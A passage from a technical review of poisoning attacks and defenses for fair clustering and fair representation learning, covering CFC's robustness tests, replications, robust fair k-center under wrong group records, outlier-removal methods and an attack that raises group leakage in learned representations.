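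The rise on DIGITS counts as robust under the definition, but the balance varied much more between runs after the attack. Its standard deviation rose from 0.002 to 0.189 on DIGITS and from 0.002 to 0.090 on MNIST-USPS. So false records disturb CFC, and on DIGITS the disturbance happened to raise the average balance. An operator clusters the data once, and that run could easily have a balance below the original 0.145.

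Before the attack, KFC had a higher balance than CFC on two datasets, at 0.730 on MNIST-USPS and 0.653 on DIGITS. But KFC's clusters there were nearly useless. Their normalized mutual information (NMI) with the true digits was about 0.07, and clusters unrelated to the content of the images tend to be balanced anyway. CFC's best result is that it combined some fairness with some quality on MNIST-USPS, where its NMI was 0.269 before the attack and 0.287 after it.

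On every dataset, at least one other algorithm had a higher NMI than CFC, both before and after the attack, although Chhabra and colleagues describe CFC as superior in both fairness and clustering performance. On Office-31, attacked SFD still matched the object categories better than CFC did, with an NMI of 0.768 against 0.698.

### Missing clusters on Office-31

The entropy score ranks the algorithms on Office-31 in the opposite order, with SFD at 9.675 under the attack and CFC at 6.009. SFD's score stayed high because one bad cluster barely changes the entropy score, but that doesn't explain why CFC scored only 5.995 even before the attack, when its balance of 0.609 means that no cluster was badly skewed.

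CFC's balance of 0.609 and entropy of 6.0 are hard to reconcile if there are 31 clusters. Office-31 has 795 images from one source and 498 from the other. A cluster that meets a balance of 0.609 contributes at least 0.27 to the entropy score, so 31 of them would give at least 8.4. A total of 6.0 fits only about 18 to 22 clusters, since no cluster can contribute more than 0.347. Unless the scoring code treats some clusters differently in the two scores, CFC left about ten of the 31 clusters empty. CFC's accuracy of 0.51, against 0.69 for SFD, is consistent with this, because accuracy matches each cluster to one category, and with 22 clusters the images of at least nine categories count as errors.

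Merging clusters can never lower the balance, so an algorithm that forms about 20 clusters has an advantage over one that forms 31, whether or not anyone attacks it. This probably explains some of CFC's lead on Office-31.

Chhabra and colleagues also ran CFC on Office-31 with J from the other two algorithms, and the results fit the same explanation. With J from FSC, the balance was the highest, at 0.650 before the attack and 0.653 after it, but the entropy score before the attack was 4.03, which by the same calculation means 12 to 14 clusters, and the accuracy was only 0.36. With J from KFC, the balance went from 0.414 to 0.385, with a standard deviation above 0.3. The NMI before the attack was 0.690, 0.610 and 0.409 with J from SFD, FSC and KFC, the same order as the NMI of those algorithms on their own. The quality of CFC's clusters seems to depend heavily on the algorithm that supplies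 J.

### Was the attack aimed at CFC?

Tests of a defense should include an attacker who knows about it. For CFC, this attacker would search for harmful records by querying CFC itself, and each query would train the network for 3,000 passes over the data. Chhabra and colleagues don't say whether the search in their defense tests queried CFC or reused records tuned against another algorithm.

The search appears not to have queried CFC, or to have learned very little from doing so. On three of the four datasets, the optimized attack left CFC with a higher balance than random changes did. On MNIST-USPS, random changes removed 33 percent of the balance and the attack removed 16 percent. On DIGITS, the attack finished above both the starting balance and the result of random changes, which would be strange if the search had been querying CFC and keeping the lowest balance it found. Any one of these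 gaps could be noise, since averages over ten runs are uncertain by several hundredths here. But against SFD on Office-31, the search easily beat random changes, with a balance of 0.062 compared with 0.212.

If that reading is right, the experiments show that CFC withstands false records in general, or false records tuned against another algorithm. That is still useful, since an attacker may not know which algorithm the operator runs. But the experiments would not show how CFC does against an attacker who trains a copy of it, and the 73 percent loss on Yale is not encouraging, since that is the one dataset where the attack clearly did more harm than random changes.

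The operator also had an advantage in these tests. Chhabra and colleagues chose R, α and β separately for each dataset by a grid search for the best fairness:

| Dataset | R | α (fair clustering) | β (structural preservation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| MNIST-USPS | 2 | 100 | 25 |
| Yale | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| DIGITS | 2 | 10 | 50 |

The ratio of β to α ranges from 100 on Office-31 to 0.2 on Yale, so there is no standard setting to copy. An operator under attack would have to tune these weights on records that the attacker has altered, and the setting that performs best on those records may not be best for the people they describe.

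### Two replications

Two teams repeated the work, and both published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They upheld the claim that CFC is robust.

Ponticelli and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reran the attack and the defense on the original datasets and got similar results. They also added FairFace (photographs of faces), OULAD (records of university students) and the Dutch census, where the groups are real traits of people. These datasets are a more valuable test than handwritten digits, for which fair clustering has no practical use. However, their poster's results for these three datasets are for KFC, so they are more relevant to the attack than to the defense.

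Skylitsis and colleagues tested three claims separately. They rated the claims that the older algorithms are volatile and that CFC resists the attack as reproduced, and the claim about the attack's damage as only partially reproduced. Their abstract omits the partial rating and presents the study as validating the original claims.

In their poster, Skylitsis, Feng and colleagues (*[Re] Robust Fair Clustering*) describe extending the tests to MTFL, a set of face photographs from which they drew 2,000 people with glasses and 2,000 without. CFC again did better than the other algorithms. It also withstood their new attacks, which they developed with SFD on Office-31. This is further evidence about attacks built for another algorithm. They left a more effective attack strategy for future work, along with a wider grid search for which they had lacked the computing time.

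In their ablation, Skylitsis and colleagues varied α and β and found that the two weights had minimal influence on CFC, which weakens the complaint about tuning. They took this as a sign that the design is robust, but both weights apply to the losses that use group records, so the records may instead have little influence on the clusters. That would explain why CFC resists false records, and it would leave unclear how much fairness the method adds when the records are true. Running the network with both weights at 0 and comparing its balance with the full version's would settle much of this.

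Neither replication was built from scratch, since Skylitsis and colleagues refined the original code and Ponticelli's team used a similar experimental framework. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the published numbers were a fluke of one machine or one set of runs. It is much weaker evidence about choices built into the setup, such as how the code scores an empty cluster or which algorithm the search queries.

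### No guarantee

Duppala and colleagues object that CFC has no theoretical guarantee. None of its three losses contains a lower or upper bound on a group's share of a cluster. An operator who needs every group to make up at least 40 percent of every cluster therefore cannot specify that in CFC, and can only check the shares after running it. If the records are poisoned, that check is also unreliable because it uses the same false group labels.

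Their criticism of the random draw applies here too. In all their tests, Chhabra and colleagues scattered the attacker's records over the whole dataset, which suits a method that works with group totals. Suppose 1,000 red people are spread over ten clusters, 100 in each. If 150 scattered red people are listed as blue, every cluster's red total drops from 100 to about 85. L_f depends on how a group's total is divided among clusters, so its targets barely move. If all 150 come from two neighboring clusters, the red totals there drop to 25 while the others stay at 100. Those two clusters would appear short of red people, and CFC's loss would draw more into them, although they already have their full share.

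## Fair clustering that allows for wrong group records

Unlike CFC, two other defenses use share bounds, and their bounds allow for errors in the group records. Probabilistic fair clustering uses the probability that each person belongs to each group, while robust fair clustering uses only a limit on how many records are wrong. There is little other work on the problem. *Fair Clustering* (2024), a critique of the field, concludes that researchers have largely ignored the case where group memberships are unknown.

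### A probability for every person

Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, assume that the operator knows, for each person v and group h, the probability p_vh that v belongs to h. A model that guesses people's groups can supply these probabilities. The fairness rule then uses the expected number of group members in place of the recorded number. For a cluster C and share bounds l and u, it requires

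l · |C| ≤ Σ p_vh ≤ u · |C|, summed over the people v in C.

If the four people in a cluster have probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being red, the expected number of red members is two, so the cluster counts as half red.

For two groups, the algorithm takes its centers from an ordinary clustering method, as Bera and colleagues do. A linear program then assigns each person fractionally to the centers, and a network-flow step rounds these to whole assignments. It sorts the people in each cluster by probability and rounds among people with similar values, so each cluster's expected count changes by at most one person. If the ordinary method's objective value is at most α times the optimum, the result's is at most α + 2 times that of the best clustering that meets the rule.

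On 4,521 bank customers, each with a 70 or 80 percent chance that their recorded marital status was correct, ordinary k-means violated the fairness bounds by up to 25 expected members. The new algorithm violated them by less than one and raised the clustering cost by under 2 percent. Esmaeili and colleagues also tried assigning everyone to their most likely group and running a standard fair algorithm, which gave a much higher clustering cost for the same fairness. Assigning people this way can also make the bounds impossible to meet. If everyone is 51 percent likely to be red, everyone is labeled red, and no cluster can be about half red.

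The method's weakness is that the rule holds only on average. Duppala and colleagues illustrate this with 14 points, each red or blue with probability one half. Every clustering of these points is fair in expectation. In a split into two clusters of seven, for example, each cluster has 3.5 expected red members. But the true groups could be completely segregated, with seven reds in one cluster and seven blues in the other.

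How much this matters depends on whether the errors are independent. If the 14 group memberships were separate coin flips, both clusters would each be a single color about once in 4,000 tries. In a cluster of 1,000 people, the red share would typically differ from one half by only 1.6 percentage points. Esmaeili and colleagues prove a general version of this for large clusters with independent groups. They use it to handle more than two groups by drawing a random group for each person and solving the ordinary fair problem with a minimum cluster size. A later correction to the paper raised the method's stated running time, because the method has to try up to 2^k ways of closing centers.

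The rule doesn't make the errors independent, though. A model's mistakes or an attacker's changes may be concentrated in one neighborhood, and a clustering algorithm puts neighbors together. *Fair Clustering via Hierarchical Fair-Dirichlet Process* (2023) describes a Bayesian alternative that produced fairer clusters than the method of Esmaeili and colleagues in simulations where 70 to 90 percent of labels were right. It also takes a known probability for each person and draws each person's group separately, so it doesn't account for concentrated errors either.

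### A limit on the number of errors

Duppala and colleagues replace the probabilities with two limits per group, which the operator supplies. For a group h, m⁻ is the largest number of people whose records wrongly place them in h, and m⁺ is the largest number who belong to h but whose records place them elsewhere. With two groups, red and blue, anyone wrongly recorded as red belongs to blue and vice versa, so two numbers cover both groups. The probabilistic method would need 3,000 probabilities for 3,000 people. The limits can differ between groups, which is useful when people have a motive to claim one group rather than another.

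The uncertainty set contains every assignment of people to groups that these limits allow. Suppose two points are recorded as red and two as blue, and at most two red records and one blue record are wrong. There are four cases for the red points (no errors, an error in either one, or errors in both) and three for the blue points (no errors or an error in either one). The uncertainty set therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 assignments. If both blue records could also be wrong, it would have 16, which is every way to color four points red or blue.

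Robust fair k-center is the problem of finding the clustering with the smallest radius (the largest distance from any person to their center) in which every group's share of every cluster stays within its bounds under every group assignment in the uncertainty set. A solution is λ-violating if no share misses its bounds by more than λ under any of those assignments. With bounds of 40 and 60 percent and λ = 0.01, every share lies between 39 and 61 percent under all of them.

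The June 2024 version of this work by Duppala and colleagues let the operator limit the total number of errors or the number between each pair of groups. It needed up to 1 + ℓ(ℓ − 1) parameters for ℓ groups, while the version published in 2025 needs at most 2ℓ.

Checking every assignment directly is hopeless. With 50 red and 50 blue records and up to five errors in each, there are about 5.6 trillion of them. But the worst case for any cluster is simple, because it is the one where all the errors fall inside that cluster. Duppala and colleagues prove that the whole set of requirements is equivalent to two checks for each cluster and group:

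(recorded members of h + m⁺) / |C| ≤ u and (recorded members of h − m⁻) / |C| ≥ l.

These checks are equivalent to ordinary share bounds with a safety margin that shrinks as the cluster grows. If 30 records may be wrong in each direction and the true shares must lie between 40 and 60 percent, the recorded shares must lie between 45 and 55 percent in a cluster of 600, and between 41 and 59 percent in a cluster of 3,000.

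The margin stops the record attack from exploiting loose bounds. In the example of the two segregated towns, 15 false records were enough to meet a 15 percent minimum. With m⁻ = 15, a cluster of 100 people needs 30 blue records, so at least 15 of its members are truly blue.

The margin also protects the balance of the honest members. Suppose a cluster has 150 red and 150 blue records and the attacker controls 30 of them. At worst all 30 are the same color, and the honest members split 120 to 150, or 44 to 56 percent. This limit holds whatever records the attacker chooses, so the defense doesn't need testing against an attacker who knows about it.

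### How many clusters the margin allows

The price of the margin is a minimum cluster size. Suppose a group's recorded share of a cluster is exactly its overall share r, and up to m of its records may be wrong in either direction. The upper check becomes r|C| + m ≤ u|C|, so

|C| ≥ m / (u − r).

With r = 0.5, bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, and m = 30, both bounds require a cluster to have at least 300 people. A cluster whose recorded shares are off center needs more, such as 600 if 55 percent are recorded as red.

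So 3,000 people can form at most ten clusters, whatever the mix in each. To see this, add up the upper check over all k clusters, which gives n·r + k·m ≤ u·n for a dataset of n people, or

k ≤ n(u − r) / m.

According to Duppala and colleagues, a robust solution exists exactly when u ≥ (n·r + m)/n and l ≤ (n·r − m)/n for every group. The first condition is the same inequality with k = 1, and if a single cluster holding everyone fails the test, no clustering can pass.

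The maximum number of clusters, k, depends on the fraction of wrong records, not on the size of the dataset. Suppose there are two equal groups, and each must make up between 40 and 60 percent of every cluster. If one percent of records are wrong in each direction, k can be at most ten. At 3.75 percent, the smaller budget in the record attack, it can be at most two. At the larger budget of 15 percent, no clustering qualifies. Ruling out most of the errors in one direction would not raise the limit, because errors in the other direction impose the same one.

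The problem is worst when data are divided into many small clusters. If each group's share of a cluster must stay within ten percentage points of its overall share, the 1,293 images of Office-31 can form 31 clusters only if m is at most 4. The record attack controlled about 48 records even at its smaller budget.

This looks like a severe restriction, partly because it assumes the worst about where errors fall. Suppose that a tenth of all records are wrong, scattered independently, and a cluster has 150 red and 150 blue records. The errors mostly cancel, and the true red share typically differs from one half by about 1.7 percentage points. Allowing only one cluster is far too cautious for errors of that kind, but not for an attacker who can concentrate the errors in one cluster.

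### From a guessed radius to a clustering

Duppala and colleagues' algorithm guesses a radius R and tests whether it can work.

1. Pick any person as a center and set aside everyone within 2R of them. Repeat with the people who remain until nobody is left.
2. If there are more than k centers, the guess is too small.
3. Otherwise, a linear program assigns people, in fractions, to centers within 3R of them, subject to the checks with the safety margin.
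4. A binary search over the distances between pairs of people finds the smallest R at which both tests succeed.
5. A network-flow step turns the fractions into whole assignments, without sending anyone to a center that the linear program had ruled out for them.

Let R* be the smallest radius of any robustly fair clustering, and suppose R is at least R*. Two members of the same optimal cluster are at most 2R* apart, while the chosen centers are more than 2R apart. Each optimal cluster therefore contains at most one chosen center, so there are at most k chosen centers.

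A valid assignment to these centers also exists. It assigns each whole optimal cluster to the chosen center inside it or, if there is none, to a chosen center within 2R of the cluster's old center. Each point is then at most R* + 2R ≤ 3R from its assigned center. Merged clusters still pass the checks, because a merged cluster has to allow for the m errors only once, whereas each of its parts already allowed for all m. The search therefore stops at a radius no larger than R*, and the final clustering has a radius of at most 3R*.

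Taking the centers from an ordinary clustering method, as the probabilistic algorithm does, would fail here. With two red points, two blue points, one possible error in each direction and bounds of 25 and 75 percent, the formula above allows only one cluster. An ordinary algorithm asked for two centers returns two, but they can't both stay open. Step 1 avoids this problem because a larger guess produces fewer centers.

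Rounding changes a cluster's size, and each group's count in it, by less than one person. Duppala and colleagues show that this limits the violation λ to 2 divided by the sum of m⁻ over all groups. With two groups and m = 30, that is 2/60, or about 3 percentage points. Their proof uses only the fact that a cluster has at least 60 people. In the example it has at least 300, and using that number in the same proof lowers the limit to about half a point. The published bound is useless when errors are very few. With two groups and m = 1, it allows a violation of 1, the largest possible.

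### Tests on census and bank data

Duppala and colleagues ran the algorithm on three public datasets: Adult (grouped by sex), Bank (grouped by marital status) and Census1990 (grouped into three age bands). Bank had about 4,500 people and the others about 32,000 each. They set the number of clusters to ten and varied m from 1 to 10 percent of the dataset size. They compared the algorithm with the fair algorithm of Bera and colleagues, which assumes the records are correct, and, on the two datasets with two groups, with the probabilistic method.

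The robust algorithm's fairness violations were exactly zero in more than half of the cases and between 0.00001 and 0.001 in the rest. The other two algorithms had violations as high as 0.6. In the worst case for Bera and colleagues' algorithm, a cluster was missing one group entirely on Adult and on Bank, and a cluster contained only one group on Census1990.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because, for about half of the tested range, the robust algorithm can only put everyone in a single cluster, which is perfectly fair but useless for segmentation. The share bounds were the tightest that kept every tested m feasible, ten percentage points either side of each group's overall share. With those bounds, the formula above allows ten clusters only at m = 1 percent, two at 5 percent, and one beyond that. Duppala and colleagues note that the radius grew with m and jumped where the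 algorithm opened fewer centers. The results at 1 or 2 percent are the ones that matter for a real operator.

The probabilistic method was tested in 200 trials. In each trial, for every cluster and group, all the members of that group in that cluster switched color together with probability m/n. Duppala and colleagues call this generous because an adversary could do worse. But one such switch in a large cluster can alter thousands of records, while the robust algorithm was tested with only m errors per group. The test does show the danger of correlated errors, but it doesn't compare the two methods at the same poison budget.

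On a diabetes dataset with five clusters and bounds of 30 and 75 percent, the radii of the three algorithms differed by at most 4 units of distance, but both comparison methods reached or came close to the largest possible violation, 0.3. On Bank, with m between 0.1 and 1 percent, halving the limit in one direction gave a smaller radius than using the full limit in both. The robust algorithm was faster than the others on Adult and Census1990, because it used fewer centers and so had a smaller linear program to solve. On Bank it was at most 20 seconds slower.

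Duppala and colleagues left CFC out of their comparison because they considered it inapplicable to their problem. They could still have measured the group shares in its clusters after the worst m errors, as they did for Bera and colleagues' algorithm. So there is no direct comparison between CFC, which has the best experimental record against the attack, and their method, which has a proof.

### Where the guarantee stops

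The operator has to supply m, which can't be determined from the data. Setting it too low does limited harm, since j errors beyond m can change a group's share of a cluster C by at most j/|C|, or 5 percentage points for 15 extra errors in a cluster of 300. Setting it too high reduces the number of clusters. Auditing a sample of records could give an estimate of m for ordinary mistakes, but not for an attack that comes after the audit.

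When a model predicts the groups, the error rate is often far too high for this method. Esmaeili and colleagues trained a classifier to predict age bands from census records, and it was right about 68 percent of the time. If two equal groups had 16 percent of all people misrecorded in each direction, the bounds would have to be at least as wide as 34 to 66 percent, and even then only putting everyone in a single cluster would be certain to satisfy them. The method suits an operator who has mostly reliable records and worries about a few bad ones.

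The proof covers k-center only. The two checks with the safety margin don't depend on the objective, so they would also protect the shares in a k-median or k-means clustering. A way to choose centers with a proven bound on the objective value is still missing for k-median and k-means. Nobody seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026, though there is progress on related problems. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) covers all three objectives when the clusters must meet share bounds and the centers must also be diverse. *Relative Error Fair Clustering in the Weak-Strong Oracle Model* (2025) deals with unreliable distances rather than unreliable group records.

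Duppala and colleagues' model also doesn't cover invented people or altered coordinates. The share bounds still work with invented people if the operator counts them in m, because removing up to m false members from a cluster leaves the real members' shares within bounds, by the same arithmetic as for controlled records. Cluster quality has no such protection. Suppose all the real people are within 12 units of one another and an attacker adds one person at least 90 units from all of them. One person is too few to form a cluster, so the added person must share one with real people, and the algorithm can't accept a guess R below 30. Step 1 then sets aside everyone within 60 units of the first real person it picks, which includes all the real people. They now have one center among them, however many clusters they formed before. Moving one existing person's coordinates that far would have the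 same effect.

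## Fair clustering that discards outliers

Duppala and colleagues' algorithm fails on a lone distant person because it must assign that person to a cluster. Clustering with outliers drops this requirement. The operator sets a number z, the algorithm may leave up to z points unassigned, and the objective counts only the assigned points. Charikar and colleagues introduced the idea in 2001 to deal with noisy data. Researchers have since combined it with several kinds of fairness rule, also to handle noise rather than attackers.

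### One distant point

Suppose a dataset has 600 points in six piles of 100, arranged in two rows and three columns. The top row is red and the bottom row is blue. The rows are 1 unit apart, and neighboring columns are 1.1 units apart. K-center with three centers, which must be data points, puts one center in each column. Every point is then within 1 unit of a center, and each cluster is half red and half blue, so the balance is 1.

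An attacker then adds one person 100 units away from everyone else. Without a center at that person, the radius would be at least 100, so one center goes there. The other two work best at the middle piles of the two rows, where they keep all the real people within 1.1 units. Each row becomes a cluster, one entirely red and the other entirely blue, and the balance falls to 0. In the earlier k-center example, the distant point merged two clusters, which can't lower the balance. Here the best two clusters are not a merger of the best three, so a single point can segregate a dataset of any size.

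With z = 1, the algorithm can leave out the invented person, put all three centers back in the columns and return to a radius of 1. Leaving out a real person would keep the radius at 1.1, so the best solution leaves out the invented one. Leaving out the invented person also helps a fair algorithm with share bounds. With that person included, its radius is at least 100, so the objective no longer favors the columns over any other fair clustering of the real people.

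If the attacker adds two distant people and z is still 1, one of them keeps a center and the rows come back. So z must be at least the number of points the attacker can add. One option is then to remove exactly the attacker's points, so the best radius after z removals is no larger than the best radius for the honest points alone. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 3 therefore keeps its radius within three times the best radius for the honest points. This guarantee protects cluster quality whichever points the algorithm removes, but it doesn't cover balance.

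### What the published algorithms guarantee

Amagata (2024), in *Fair k-center Clustering with Outliers*, limits how many centers each protected group may supply. The centers summarize the data, like the pictures an image search shows for a query, and the limits stop one group from filling the summary.

The algorithm starts from a guess r of the best radius and a random first center. It collects all points more than 2r from every center. If there are more than (1 + ε)z of them, it picks one at random as the next center and repeats. Otherwise, it stops and discards them. At most z of the collected points are true outliers, so each pick is an ordinary point with probability at least ε/(1 + ε). After stopping, the algorithm swaps some centers for nearby members of other groups to meet the limits.

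The approximation guarantee holds only if every pick is an ordinary point, and the proven probability of that shrinks quickly as k grows. In Amagata's main tests, with k = 100 and ε = 9, this probability was about 1 in 34,000. The algorithm did much better in practice. On Adult, with 200 distant points injected, its average radius was 20, compared with 71 for a fair method that ignores outliers while choosing its centers. But in those tests, every method could discard up to 2,000 points, ten times the number injected.

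Limiting the number of centers from each group doesn't ensure that clusters are balanced. For example, an all-red cluster with a red center and an all-blue cluster with a blue center satisfy a limit of one center per group. *FPT Approximations for Fair Sum of Radii with Outliers* (2026) also applies fairness to the choice of centers.

Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Ratio Preservation via Outliers for Fair k-Center Clustering*, require an exact group ratio in every cluster. If no one can be left out, 999 red and 1,001 blue people must all go in one cluster, because no smaller group matches the overall ratio exactly. Leaving out two blue people allows many small clusters with a 1 to 1 ratio.

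When blue people outnumber red ones and the target ratio is 1 to 1, the algorithm adapts the fairlet method. It raises the maximum distance allowed between partners until every red person can have their own blue partner. It then discards the blue people without partners, runs the greedy k-center rule on the red people only, and assigns each pair to the center nearest its red member.

In the best clustering, every red person shares a cluster with a blue partner at most twice the best radius away, so the pairing succeeds with links no longer than that. The greedy rule then leaves each red person within twice the best radius of a center, so a blue person is at most four times the best radius from their center. With a target of t blue people per red one, the algorithm leaves out exactly |B| − t|R| blue people and no red ones, where |B| and |R| are the sizes of the two groups.

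Arutyunova and colleagues tested this method on 385 samples of 600 to 1,000 people each. It gave lower clustering costs than the earlier practice of discarding the surplus at random. They also describe a variant for two groups and a 1 to 1 target, with a cost factor of 11. This variant can remove people from both groups, up to a limit z that the operator sets.

Two papers use a notion of fairness without protected groups, in which each person should have a center among their n/k nearest neighbors. *Linear Programming based Approximation to Individually Fair k-Clustering with Outliers* (Maity, Das and Dasgupta, 2024) shows how an outlier can distort this too, using an example of two well-separated clusters with one person midway between them. That person is entitled to a nearby center, so one of the two centers must move toward the middle, which raises the cost for its cluster. The paper's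 algorithm uses a linear program to decide whom to leave out. Everyone who remains has a center within 16 times the distance to their n/k-th nearest neighbor. The number of people left out has no proven limit, though in tests it was at most three times the target m.

Maity, Das and Dasgupta (2025), in *Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers*, prove that their algorithm discards at most m + (mk/ε) log(nΔ) points, where Δ is the largest distance divided by the smallest. If m is 1 percent of the data, k = 10 and ε = 0.25, this limit exceeds the number of points in the dataset. In tests on about 40,000 records with m = 400, the algorithm discarded between 463 and 905. They leave extending the method to balance for future work.

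Share bounds, the rule closest to balance, can also be combined with outlier removal. Dabas, Gupta and Inamdar (2023), in *FPT Approximations for Capacitated/Fair Clustering with Outliers*, bound each group's share of every cluster and cap how many people are discarded from each group. Jaiswal and Kumar (2023), in *Clustering What Matters in Constrained Settings*, give a general method that tries deleting each of many candidate sets of m points, runs an existing fair algorithm after each deletion and keeps the result with the lowest clustering objective. This barely raises the approximation factor, but the number of runs grows as ((k + m)ℓ/ε)^O(m) for ℓ groups. With k = m = 10, two groups and ε = 0.1, it takes about 10^26 runs even if the hidden constant is 1.

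| Method | What the fairness rule covers | Cost relative to the best | Points left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amagata, k-center | Number of centers from each group | 3 + γ, for any small γ | At most (1 + ε)z |
| Arutyunova and colleagues, k-center | Exact group ratio in every cluster | 4 for 1 to t, 14 for other ratios | The surplus over the ratio, none from the smallest group |
| Maity and colleagues, 2024 | A center near each person | 12 for k-means, 24 for k-median | No proven limit |
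| Maity and colleagues, 2025 | A center near each person | A constant, for k-means | m + (mk/ε) log(nΔ) |
| Dabas and colleagues, 2023 | Group shares in every cluster | 3 + ε for k-median, 9 + ε for k-means | A set number from each group |

### Planted points that stay in

Removal works on distant points because they add a lot to the clustering cost. The attack on k-median plants copies on the centers that the attacker wants, where they add nothing. Take the rectangle with W = 1.01 and 250 people at each corner, in which six copies on each left corner make k-median separate red from blue. Suppose the algorithm may now remove 12 points, the number planted. For the segregated clustering, it does best to drop 12 real people from the right corners, which lowers the cost from 505 to 492.88. For the fair clustering, 12 removals lower the cost from 506 to 494. The algorithm therefore still chooses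 the segregated clustering, keeping every planted point and discarding 12 real people. The removals even help the attacker slightly, since five copies on each left corner would now be enough.

Attackers were avoiding outlier detection before anyone attacked fairness. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that an attacker can hide some attack samples inside existing clusters. In their 2019 attack on cluster quality, Chhabra and colleagues kept the altered point from looking like an outlier because a defender "may simply discard it." In a record attack, the attacker doesn't need this precaution, because the people with false records keep their true coordinates, and a defender looking at distances has no reason to remove them.

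Invented people who are not discarded also count toward the bounds on group shares, though the safety margin of Duppala and colleagues can allow for them. The two defenses would work well together, since discarding outliers limits the damage to distances and the margin limits the damage to group shares, but none of the algorithms above combines them.

Exact ratios allow other attacks. The main algorithm of Arutyunova and colleagues never leaves out a member of the smallest group, so it must keep a distant invented person recorded as a member of that group. With 300 red and 310 blue people, one invented red person 100 units from the real people is paired with a real blue person, and the radius rises to at least 100.

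The attacker can also change the ratio. Arutyunova and colleagues suggest setting t to the larger group's size divided by the smaller's, rounded down. For 100 red and 200 blue people, t is 2 and nobody is discarded. If the attacker adds one red person anywhere in the data, 200/101 rounds down to 1, and the algorithm discards 99 of the 200 blue people. If the attacker instead changes one person's record from blue to red, the algorithm discards 98. Fixing t at 2 in advance wouldn't help, because 101 red people would need 202 blue partners.

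### Who gets left out

Removing outliers can do harm even without an attacker, because the people farthest from the centers may belong mostly to one group. *Fair Clustering* describes how this can happen when an analyst flags distant points after running a fair algorithm, which may have sent some people to distant centers to achieve balance. In the two segregated towns from the record attack, a minimum share of 15 percent makes the algorithm send 15 people each way. If the analyst then removes those 30 people as outliers because they are the farthest from their centers, both clusters are again a single color, and the balance drops from 0.3 to 0. The 2023 method with share bounds avoids this by enforcing the bounds while removing people.

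Dabas, Khuller and Rivkin (2025), in *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers*, measured how unevenly removals fall across groups. Facility location is like k-median, except that each center has an opening cost and the number of centers is not fixed. Let ℓ_g be the number of people that the operator allows the algorithm to leave out of group g, and ℓ′_g the number it actually leaves out. Then

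unfairness = max(1, the largest ℓ′_g/ℓ_g over all groups).

Suppose a dataset has 900 red and 100 blue people, and the operator allows the algorithm to leave out 45 red and 5 blue. If it leaves out 30 red and 20 blue instead, the total is still 50, but the unfairness score is 20/5 = 4. A score of 1 means that no group exceeded its allowance.

One synthetic dataset had 500 people in one group and 50 in another that was more widely scattered and centered elsewhere. On it, methods without a fairness rule reached an unfairness of 13 or 14, which is about as high as the score can go. The smaller group is one eleventh of the data, so with proportional allowances a method that discarded only its members would score 11, and rounding a small allowance down can push the score higher. On the Adult and Bank datasets, the same kinds of methods had maximum scores between 1.12 and 2. The fair methods scored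 at or close to 1, with a maximum of 1.12 for facility location. Fairness added almost nothing to the facility location objective and somewhat more to the k-median objective.

Their k-median method adds a penalty for each person left out, inversely proportional to the allowance of that person's group. The proven guarantees are weaker than the method's results in tests. With two groups, one setting guarantees a clustering cost at most 12 times the optimum, but may leave out up to three times each group's allowance.

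A clustering can score perfectly on this measure and still be segregated. Dabas and colleagues illustrate their problem with 60 people in three clusters of 20, with a different group in each outer cluster and a mix of both groups in the middle one. If the algorithm may leave out 20 people, they recommend serving the two outer clusters. This leaves out ten people from each group, so the unfairness is a perfect 1, but each remaining cluster contains only one group, so the balance is 0.

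Separate removal limits for each group can also reduce the number of points an attacker needs to add. In the dataset of 900 red and 100 blue people, if there is a single limit of 50 removals, an attacker must add 51 distant points to guarantee that at least one remains. If the limits are 45 red and 5 blue, six distant points recorded as blue are enough.

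## Attacks on fair representations and other unsupervised learners

An organization that wants every use of a dataset to be fair, not only clustering, can try to remove information about people's protected group from the data itself. In fair representation learning, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's record into a vector of a few dozen numbers. Training pushes the encoder to leave out anything that reveals the person's group. In *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank that could use one vector per customer to decide who gets a credit card, and later for new products, without checking fairness again each time.

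### What a fair vector guarantees

The usual measure of fairness here is the mutual information I(a, z) between a person's group a and their vector z. It is 0 when the vector and the group are independent. With two groups of equal size, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the vector determines the group.

Processing z further can't add information about a, so any classifier g whose only input is z satisfies I(a, g(z)) ≤ I(a, z). If I(a, z) is 0, every such classifier must give both groups favorable decisions at the same rate, which is the fairness rule known as demographic parity. For two groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the two rates to √(2I(a, z)). The gap is at most 10 percentage points when I(a, z) is 0.005, and at most 40 when it is 0.08.

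Liu and colleagues attacked four models, only one of which, ICVAE-US, learns without class labels. Its encoder turns a record into a vector, and its decoder reconstructs the record from the vector. The decoder receives the group separately, so the vector doesn't need to contain it. ICVAE-S works the same way but also uses the class label, such as whether a customer has good credit. CFAIR and CFAIR-EO use labels too. Both train a second network to predict the group from the vector, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. All four models need group membership data for training.

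### How the attack raises the leak

The attacker can alter some of the training records and knows everything about the model. They change only ordinary features, such as working hours, and leave the group records and class labels true. As in clustering, the problem has two levels:

maximize I(a, z) over the alterations Δ, where z comes from the encoder trained on the clean and the altered records together.

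Neither level can be solved exactly, so Liu and colleagues approximate both. The mutual information between a group label and a long vector has no simple formula, and there is no formula for the encoder a neural network will learn from given data.

They replace the information with Fisher's linear discriminant score, which measures how well a straight cut separates two groups of points:

s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁ + cI)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁).

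Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average vectors, S₀ and S₁ are their covariance matrices, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant (0.0001) that keeps the calculation stable. If the vector is a single number, normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each group, and the averages are 1 apart, s is 0.5. A cut halfway between the averages then identifies the group correctly for 69 percent of people. If the averages are 2 apart, s is 2 and the cut is right for 84 percent.

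The score can miss a leak, because it is 0 whenever the two groups have the same average. For example, if every red person has the value 0 and the blue people are split evenly between −1 and +1, then s = 0, although the vector reveals everyone's group. Liu and colleagues note that the score is optimal when both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, and they found that it tracked the leak closely in their experiments.

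For the other level they use gradient matching, a technique from earlier attacks on image classifiers:

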